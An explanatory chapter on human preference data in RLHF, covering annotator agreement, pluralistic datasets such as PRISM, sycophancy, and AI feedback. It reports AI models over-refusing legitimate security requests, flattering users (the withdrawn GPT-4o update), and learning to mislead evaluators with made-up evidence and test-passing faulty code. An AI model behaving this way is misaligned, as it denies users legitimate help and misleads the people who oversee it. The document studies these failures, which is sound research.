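Some over-refusal is reasonable if complying with a harmful request would be disastrous. Suppose helping a malicious user would do 10,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one. If refusing prevents the harm, a model should decline even when only one in 10,000 people making the request is malicious, although nearly all of its refusals would be unnecessary.

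Anthropic's recent models show this kind of trade-off. Anthropic reports that, in tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for a model that can write and run code, but the extra refusals mainly affect people who defend computer systems, and they may switch to a less cautious model.

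This argument doesn't justify refusing to explain where to buy a can of Coke, because the possible harm is small and the purpose is clear. The argument also assumes that refusing prevents harm. If a determined user can get the same details by rewording the question, as with o3, the refusal turns away honest users without preventing harm.

Biology is a stronger case for caution, because a single detailed response could contribute to a very large harm. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts related to biological risks and found that safe completions matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. This suggests that even in biology, developers can lose less helpfulness than they would with blanket refusals. But equal safety on 620 prompts is weak evidence about very rare failures, which matter most when one response could be catastrophic.

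## Do annotators agree, and whose judgments are recorded?

Two careful annotators who read the same pair of responses often choose different ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 72.6% is a little under half of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The last column of the table shows each project's agreement on that scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

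| Data | Who is compared | Agreement rate | Chance | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Two annotators who produced training data | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Two held-out annotators, who produced none | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Reddit summaries | An annotator and a researcher | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers, after discussing the pair | about 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
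| Anthropic's conversations | An annotator and a researcher | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Best of four texts | An annotator and a researcher | 38% to 46% | 25% | 0.17 to 0.28 |

The figures for summaries come from Stiennon and colleagues, those for conversations from Bai and colleagues, and the last row from Ziegler and colleagues. The agreement rates of 46% and 63% are almost equal after correcting for chance.

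The rows are also hard to compare because agreement depends heavily on which pairs people judge. For the Reddit summaries, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent, which probably raised their figures. The 63% for Anthropic's conversations comes from only about 320 samples, which Bai and colleagues suspect were unrepresentative. InstructGPT's held-out annotators agreed more often than the main team even though they had not passed its screening test, possibly because they judged easier pairs.

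### How often is one annotator right?

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with probability $p$, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$$

With $a$ at 0.726, $p$ is 0.836, so about one label in six is wrong. A majority of three annotators is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, or 92.8%, which lowers the error rate to about one in fourteen.

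The summarization data offers a rough test of this calculation. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time, and with researchers at the same rate. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three annotators, agreement with researchers rose to 77%, close to the 78% the formula predicts.

This is a good match, but it doesn't show that the minority was wrong, because the "right answer" in the formula may just be the more common opinion. If 83.6% of people sincerely prefer one summary and 16.4% prefer the other, two random people will also agree 72.6% of the time, and a majority of three will side with the larger group 92.8% of the time.

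The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful, since annotators make some of the same mistakes. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. The table shows three situations that would each produce 72.6% agreement.

| Situation | One annotator is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 83.6% | 92.8% |
| Everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of pairs, and other errors are independent | 73.1% | 81.7% |
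| 45% of pairs are obvious, and people guess on the rest | 72.6% | 72.6% |

In the second situation, accuracy can't exceed 90%, however many people vote. In the third, voting doesn't help. The rise from 72% to 77% counts against the third explanation for the Reddit summaries, but it can't rule out shared mistakes, because the researchers may make them too.

### Checking annotators' work

Developers usually check annotators in three ways. They mix in comparisons that researchers have already judged, give some comparisons to several people, and discuss disagreements so that annotators can adjust their standards. Stiennon and colleagues used all three:

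1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators, and then drafted the instructions.
2. New annotators completed paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. Before reading a post, annotators wrote down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss.
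4. About 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to estimate agreement and showed annotators where they had differed from others.
5. Most batches included comparisons between the original posters' summaries and those of one fixed model. If annotators' preference between the two had shifted over time, their standards would probably have shifted as well. It stayed roughly constant.

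The researchers also held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the annotators who performed worst.

Once the data had been collected, however, removing the weaker parts generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators were unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the work of annotators with low agreement rates didn't help either. An annotator who is right 65% of the time still provides some information, and a reward model can average out independent errors across many similar pairs.

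The same reasoning explains why most projects pay for only one label per comparison. With a budget of 30,000 labels, a developer can have 30,000 comparisons that are each right 83.6% of the time, or 10,000 comparisons with three labels each that are right 92.8% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues usually chose more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same because of the cost. But a single label can't show whether a pair would have divided people 60 to 40 or 99 to 1.

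Agreement with reference labels can be a misleading measure of an annotator's care when annotators choose their own topics, as Bai and colleagues found with open-ended conversations. Suppose one annotator asks for recipes and matches the reference labels 85% of the time, while another asks about a painful family dispute and matches them 65% of the time. The second may be equally careful but have harder decisions to make. A 75% cutoff would remove that annotator, along with much of the data on difficult subjects. Anthropic's models also changed often during the project, so an annotator's agreement rate could change because the responses were different.

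Reward models still learned from the annotators' choices despite the low agreement. The largest one agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. One would expect this if many of the disagreements were independent errors that cancelled out in training.

A different check works even in live conversations. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022) describes a test in which each annotator talks to five ordinary models and one deliberately weaker one, in random order, and scores all six conversations. Annotators pass if they consistently score the weak model lower. This also catches people who give everything a high score, who would pass a check that uses only good reference conversations. But it can only detect carelessness about large differences, so someone could pass and still have poor judgment about two strong responses.

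### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Careful annotators can disagree. In one example from Stiennon and colleagues, the text to be summarized is about a woman whose mother left when she was 14. She is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covers both problems but wrongly states that she has doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B.

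The annotators' instructions gave more weight to the essence of a post than to accuracy, which favours A. They also included a warning that there were no hard rules for such trade-offs, so B is defensible too. A fourth vote for B would produce a tie without settling how much an error should count.

The researchers' 95% agreement after discussion suggests that people can resolve most disagreements about summaries. One person may point out an error the other missed, or they may realize that they read an instruction differently. But the researchers were colleagues who wanted to define one shared standard, and some may have deferred to others. Discussion is less likely to settle whether a chatbot should recommend prayer. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that a single "ground truth" is hard to derive when a task has several acceptable answers.

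Developers can look for signs that a disagreement reflects a real difference of opinion. If the same person answers the same question differently a week later, carelessness or uncertainty is a likely cause. If people give stable answers that vary with their religion or country, the difference is probably real. Both tests require recording who made each choice, and the second also requires some information about the annotators' backgrounds.

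### Who judged InstructGPT's responses?

Nineteen of InstructGPT's roughly 40 annotators answered a voluntary demographic survey. Of those, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and nobody was over 64. Almost 90% had a university degree. In the earlier summarization project, 45% of the 21 respondents were American and 30% were Filipino. These samples are too small and self-selected to describe the teams exactly, but neither team resembled the general public of any country.

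Other groups also influenced the data. For much of the project, the customers who supplied most of the prompts came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues also note that customers may want something their users don't, such as a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. Annotators couldn't see where a response would be used, so they couldn't take this into account.

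To test whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular annotators, the researchers divided them into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups' comparisons and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the groups they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives these figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

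The difference is small, so the reward model had mostly learned standards that the annotators shared. It also predicted an annotator's choices about as well as another annotator did. But all five groups had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test is weak evidence about people who would not have been hired or would have objected to the instructions.

### PRISM: 1,500 people judging 21 models

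Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples from the UK and US chosen to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first described themselves and what they wanted from a language model. Each then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values, and two about something controversial where they lived.

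Up to four of 21 models responded to each opening prompt, and participants rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Unlike most RLHF projects, this one gave participants no guidelines on what makes a response good, because the researchers wanted to record people's own standards.

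In the opening survey, most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were far more divided on whether a model should reflect their values, with an average of 54 and responses spread across the scale.

The ranking of the models depended on who judged them and what the conversations were about. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places among participants in the US, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. These differences are only suggestive, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings.

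The researchers then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. In the US sample, a group of 100 men tended to choose a worse model for the population than a group drawn from everyone. A group of 100 white participants appeared to choose a slightly better model for the population on average but a worse one for participants who weren't white, a difference that the average alone would not show.

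No model could satisfy everyone. When the most popular model in the US sample appeared beside three random others, participants chose it at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, so people did share some preferences.

PRISM's participants don't fully represent world opinion. They all spoke English and did paid online tasks, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. They also wrote their own prompts, so differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in topic. The researchers found that people still disagreed when their prompts were nearly identical. One group of these prompts, from seven religious and seven non-religious participants, asked whether God exists.

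### When all the responses reflect the same values

Annotators can only express preferences among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model produces four secular responses, both groups will choose among them, and the data won't show that they disagree.

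To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses. Two responses leaned toward opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and one was a model's default. Most prompts used one of two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from physical and economic security to individual self-expression.

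Preferences varied widely within all five countries. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their responses almost always leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved the other way in Hindi. An AI judge classified the models' responses and matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, so the exact figures are uncertain.

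Four responses sampled in the usual way included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", the rate rose to 60%.

They also tested whether the difference was useful for training. An AI judge replaced the annotators and always chose the response closer to one of the values. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples expressed that value better than the original model only about half of the time, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the same judge chose the training data and scored the results, the experiment shows that varied responses make a preference learnable, but not that people would like the trained models better.

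The researchers used this method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, from paid annotators in the same five countries. The table gives their comparison of it with two earlier datasets.

| | Bai and colleagues | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
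| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Annotators explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, which could help distinguish misreadings from differences in values. Zhang and colleagues also provide a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Unlike the survey, this subset isn't balanced by education or region, and data from five countries still leaves out most of the world.

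### Twenty-five judgments of each response

Ten judgments give only a rough idea of how opinion divides. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments per item, for a total of 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 comparisons. They used 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Annotators often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their choices were spread almost evenly over all the options.

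The researchers compared these judgments with the scores of six leading reward models and four AI judges. The scores tracked people's average ratings less well when annotators disagreed or when responses were of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues worry that a reward model may give quite different scores to two responses that people like equally, so that training favours one of them for no good reason.

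Part of this result would occur with any imperfect scorer. If ten responses have average ratings spread from 1 to 5, a scorer can get most of the order right by separating the good from the bad. If all ten average near 4, random errors of the same size disrupt the order more, so the correlation falls. The study does show that scores are unreliable for choosing between similar or contested responses, but not that reward models are especially bad at understanding disagreement.

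It also found that different models tend to write the same things. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most described time as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver. Taking responses from several models may therefore add less variety than a developer expects.

### What to do with a 60 to 40 split

Suppose 100 annotators compare two responses to the grieving user, and 60 prefer the secular one while 40 prefer the one about faith. If a developer stores only the majority's choice, the data looks the same as if all 100 had agreed. If the developer asks only three people, the majority will favour the response about faith 35% of the time, so the stored choice depends partly on chance.

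Keeping all 100 votes preserves the split in the reward model. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41, which predicts a 60% chance that an annotator chooses the secular response. But reinforcement learning can remove most of the disagreement. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the secular response by $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58. If the two responses started out equally likely, the policy will give the secular one 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60 to 40 split only if $\beta$ were 1.

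Reproducing the split isn't necessarily a good goal, as the table shows. Each figure in it is the share of users who get the response they prefer.

| What the model does | Users who prefer secular | Users who prefer faith | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the secular response | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Gives the secular response 60% of the time, at random | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Guesses each user's preference and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
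| Asks the user | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If a model must treat everyone alike, following the majority satisfies the most people. A single standard is also easier to test and explain, and averaging removes careless errors. These are good reasons to combine votes on whether a summary is accurate or a recipe works. But when people want different things, a model that adapts to each person or asks what they want can do much better, and developers can't train it to do so from data that records only which response won. Some filters make this worse by discarding comparisons on which annotators differed widely, as Wang and colleagues did for the HelpSteer datasets. This removes confusing examples but may also remove the ones where opinions differ most.

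Adapting a model to its users has its own drawbacks. It requires information about them, and the model may rely on stereotypes or tailor its answers to their existing views. Kirk and colleagues add that what people prefer in a conversation isn't always good for them or for others.

That last concern matters most for harmful requests. If 40% of annotators prefer a response that helps a user stalk a former partner, the developer still shouldn't offer it to the users who would like it, because the person at risk is the former partner, who had no vote. Here a developer has good reason to set one rule for everyone and to treat votes against it as a sign that annotators misunderstood the rule or reject it.

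Developers have to decide whose view of harm should count. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group that a joke targets. If 90% of them and 30% of the other annotators find it demeaning, only 36% of all annotators object, so a majority vote would mark the joke as acceptable. If the developer gave the two groups equal weight, the weighted share objecting would be 60%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to a minority group when a response affects it disproportionately. A developer can try both weightings only if the data includes each annotator's vote and enough information to identify the groups.

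## What do annotators reward by mistake?

Random annotator errors mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but errors that annotators share do not, and more data makes them easier to learn. Suppose two responses are equally good, but annotators choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. In 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so that result could easily be luck. In 10,000 comparisons, it is half a point, so a reward model can learn the bias reliably. Taking the majority choice of three annotators makes the bias slightly worse, raising 55% to 57.5%.

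Checks based on agreement also fail to catch mistakes that annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators work under shared conditions, which can bias them all in the same direction. For example, if they are all in a hurry, they may all miss the same false claim.

Training then exaggerates the bias, as it did with the 60 to 40 split between the secular response and the one about faith. With the same KL penalty, a policy that initially gave both responses equally often would end up giving the agreeable one 88% of the time.

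Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. Let $p$ be the reference model's chance of endorsing a belief that the user has expressed. As the strength of training, $1/\beta$, rises from zero, that chance initially changes at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the bracket contains the average score of responses that endorse the belief minus the average score of the rest. Light training can therefore increase agreement even if the highest-scoring response corrects the user. In the paper's experiments, such gaps were common, and they changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration.

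### Copying and length

The summarization model that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying was partly a sensible strategy, because the model's summaries were usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. Another version, which had first learned to imitate human summaries, copied only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate.

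Annotators also preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, and accuracy doesn't explain this preference. They liked the first three sentences of the source even more, which fits the researchers' suspicion that some annotators mainly checked for copying.

Length caused a subtler problem in the follow-up project. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators make small edits that improved a summary. The reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people preferred it (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, the rate fell to 76.4% for people and much further, to 62.6%, for the reward model. The model may have relied on length because longer summaries usually cover more, and length is easier to learn than coverage.

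### Training too hard on an imperfect score

Training against a biased score can still improve a policy if the optimization isn't too strong. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, with different strengths of KL penalty. Annotators compared the policies' summaries with the human reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

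Bai and colleagues looked for the same problem in conversations. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust.

Comparing reward models trained on separate halves of the data detects errors that one model learned from its half, but it can't detect a bias present in both halves. If all the annotators favoured long responses, for instance, both models would score longer responses higher, and their agreement would look like progress.

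### Confident mistakes

Bai and colleagues' annotators often overlooked broken links, which take seconds to check, so they probably also missed many errors that were harder to find.

The project's reward models had a similar weakness. One test question was how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched the web, then says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250 of their votes. The correct figures are 538 and 270, but the reward models strongly favoured the second response. This was the worst of three confident failures on a test where the best reward model was right 86% of the time. The example may exaggerate the problem, because people wrote the responses and the reward models had been trained only on model-written text.

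A policy trained on such scores might learn to sound right instead of being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, or ten minutes to judge a program. One of the reward models was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' responses.

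| Task | Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Stories | Human judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. In the story task, the trained models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

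However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in how the models were trained (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The policy saw only the start of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the story at all, so they could reward plausible arguments but couldn't check them.

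Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy was near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model. They did not repeat the human study.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. It does show that a policy can learn to mislead people when the reward doesn't separate true answers from merely persuasive ones. An annotator who judges a factual claim without looking it up has much the same limitation as those reward models.

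### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human comparisons reward agreeing with the user. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and then fitted a statistical model to predict annotators' choices from those features. The model was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness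 also made a response more likely to win, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

In a second experiment, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions: a persuasive one that agreed with the user's mistake and one that corrected it. When the correction had no explanation, the persuasive response scored higher 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions the persuasive response scored higher 45% of the time. Human annotators also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was tough because the researchers had picked each persuasive response from 4,096 attempts.

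Training against that reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

Agreement is a mistake only when the user is wrong or needs to hear a qualification. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they audited three public datasets in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On a separate set of test cases, the grader matched people's judgments about 92% of the time.

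| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable response still had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. The advantage was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment the less agreeable response was ahead by 2.3 points. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses, instructions and annotators, so it isn't clear which of these caused the different results.

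Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. That is a fair reading of the averages, but a weak preference can have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data, more than the 55% in the opening example. The researchers also note that a model can learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right.

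### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so they probably increased the effect. The company called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much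 on short-term feedback.

The checks before release had a similar bias. Standard evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. A trial that measures what users like can't identify flattery as a fault if they enjoy it. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the trial results are good.

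### Biases that nobody thought to look for

Sharma and colleagues chose their 23 features in advance, so they could have missed a bias they hadn't thought of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found features automatically. For each of seven datasets, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each pair of responses using a few recurring differences. They used a language model to describe each difference in words, then estimated how it affected a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

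| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14% |
| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12% |
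| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer without qualifications | +8% |

Anthropic's annotators favoured refusals of violent or illegal requests, while Chatbot Arena's users tended to vote against refusals, often choosing toxic content instead. A developer who combines the two datasets may train a model on contradictory judgments about harm.

The features account for about two thirds of what a reward model could learn from the same data, so the audit misses some of what drives people's choices. It also shows only correlations. A list may win because it is easier to read or because the better response happened to use one. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the results don't show how often people chose a confident but wrong answer.

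### What has been shown to help

Controlling for length and format mostly helps developers measure the problem. Stiennon and colleagues used only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long, but their trained models still wrote longer summaries than people did. Length explained about a third of the advantage that their 6.7-billion-parameter model had over one trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Correcting for length gives a fairer estimate of quality, but it doesn't stop the model from writing long summaries. Removing the whole effect of length could also be a mistake, because some longer summaries are better because they cover more of the post.

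The evidence is stronger for **better guidelines**. After the copying problem, OpenAI's researchers gave annotators more detailed instructions and supervised them more closely. Annotators' choices then agreed with the researchers' much more often, and the researchers confirmed that the new models weren't simply copying. They had also changed the models and the training method, so the improvement can't be attributed to the guidelines alone. The broken links show that instructions asking for honesty have limited effect when annotators have no reason to check for it.

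A reward model can also be given instructions. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Responses selected using the same reward model's scores were consistently less sycophantic with the exchange than without it.

The evidence for **fact-checking tools** is weaker. The programmers in the study by Wen and colleagues could run the code and write their own tests, yet they accepted more faulty programs after the policy was trained, despite spending slightly longer on each one. The reward had been based on simple tests, and the programmers also wrote simple tests, so the policy had learned to pass the kind of check they were using. A tool is more likely to help if it checks something the policy hasn't learned to get past. For example, opening a link would expose a made-up address, however convincing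 the response looked.

Experts can make the same mistakes if they are short of time. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers and programmers, and most became less accurate when judging the trained models. Groups of three to five people, with no time limit, produced the correct answers for the story questions. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. Giving annotators more time and access to the source may therefore matter more than hiring people with better credentials, though the study didn't compare the two. The GPT-4o testers noticed something that ordinary users missed, but that is a single case.

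**Separating the person who asks from the person who judges** removes one motive for rewarding flattery. In the misconceptions experiment, the annotators weren't the people who held the mistaken beliefs, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make their choices more reliable. The annotators still had trouble with the hardest misconceptions, partly because they weren't allowed to look anything up. An independent judge may have no wish to hear that the user is right, but can still find a false argument convincing. The experiment didn't include judges who held the beliefs themselves, so it can't show how much the separation helped.

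Developers can also correct the data or the reward after people have made their choices. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reweighting comparisons so that agreement isn't rewarded most where users need correcting, but they didn't test this. Movva and colleagues relabelled harmful examples in the Chatbot Arena data, which improved safety on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance.

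That is the clearest measured gain among these remedies, but it depends on deciding which votes were mistakes. Many people who vote against a refusal have asked a harmless question and want an answer. If a developer reversed those votes too, the reward model would learn to favour needless refusals.

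## Are human comparisons still needed when models can judge?

A language model can also compare responses. In AI feedback, a developer gives a model (the AI judge) a prompt, two responses and a principle or list of criteria, and uses the judge's choice as the label. The rest of training can stay the same. AI judges are much cheaper than annotators, and using them spares people from reading harmful text. However, AI judges make their own mistakes, and make them more consistently than people do.

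### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first assistants had learned to dodge sensitive questions, partly because annotators rewarded evasive responses. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They used human comparisons for helpfulness but no human labels for harm. Instead, they had a model judge responses using 16 written principles, the "constitution". Under one principle, the judge picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.

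Training went as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful responded to red-teaming prompts. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app.
2. The researchers had the model criticize its response under a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. The new response called hacking an invasion of privacy and warned of legal trouble. They did this four times per prompt.
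3. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten responses, along with helpful responses to ordinary prompts.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each red-teaming prompt, and an AI judge chose between them under a random principle.
5. The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on the mixture and used it for reinforcement learning.

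The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well without them. Rewriting also leaves a harmful and a harmless response to the same prompt, which a developer could store as a pair, though Bai and colleagues used only the rewritten responses.

The AI labels in the fourth step were probabilities. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.32 and "B" 0.08, rescaling makes them 0.8 and 0.2. With $q$ as the rescaled probability of the first response, the reward model's loss is

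$$L = -q\log\sigma(r_1-r_2) - (1-q)\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

which is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, or 1.39 when $q$ is 0.8. A plain choice would set no limit on the gap. When the researchers had the judge reason step by step first, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. A probability of 0.99 would call for a gap of 4.60, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the gap at 0.41, worked better.

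Annotators judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both goals, and it was almost never evasive. But this wasn't a fair comparison of human and AI labels. These annotators had been told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while those who provided the older human labels had not. New human labels collected with that instruction might have worked as well.

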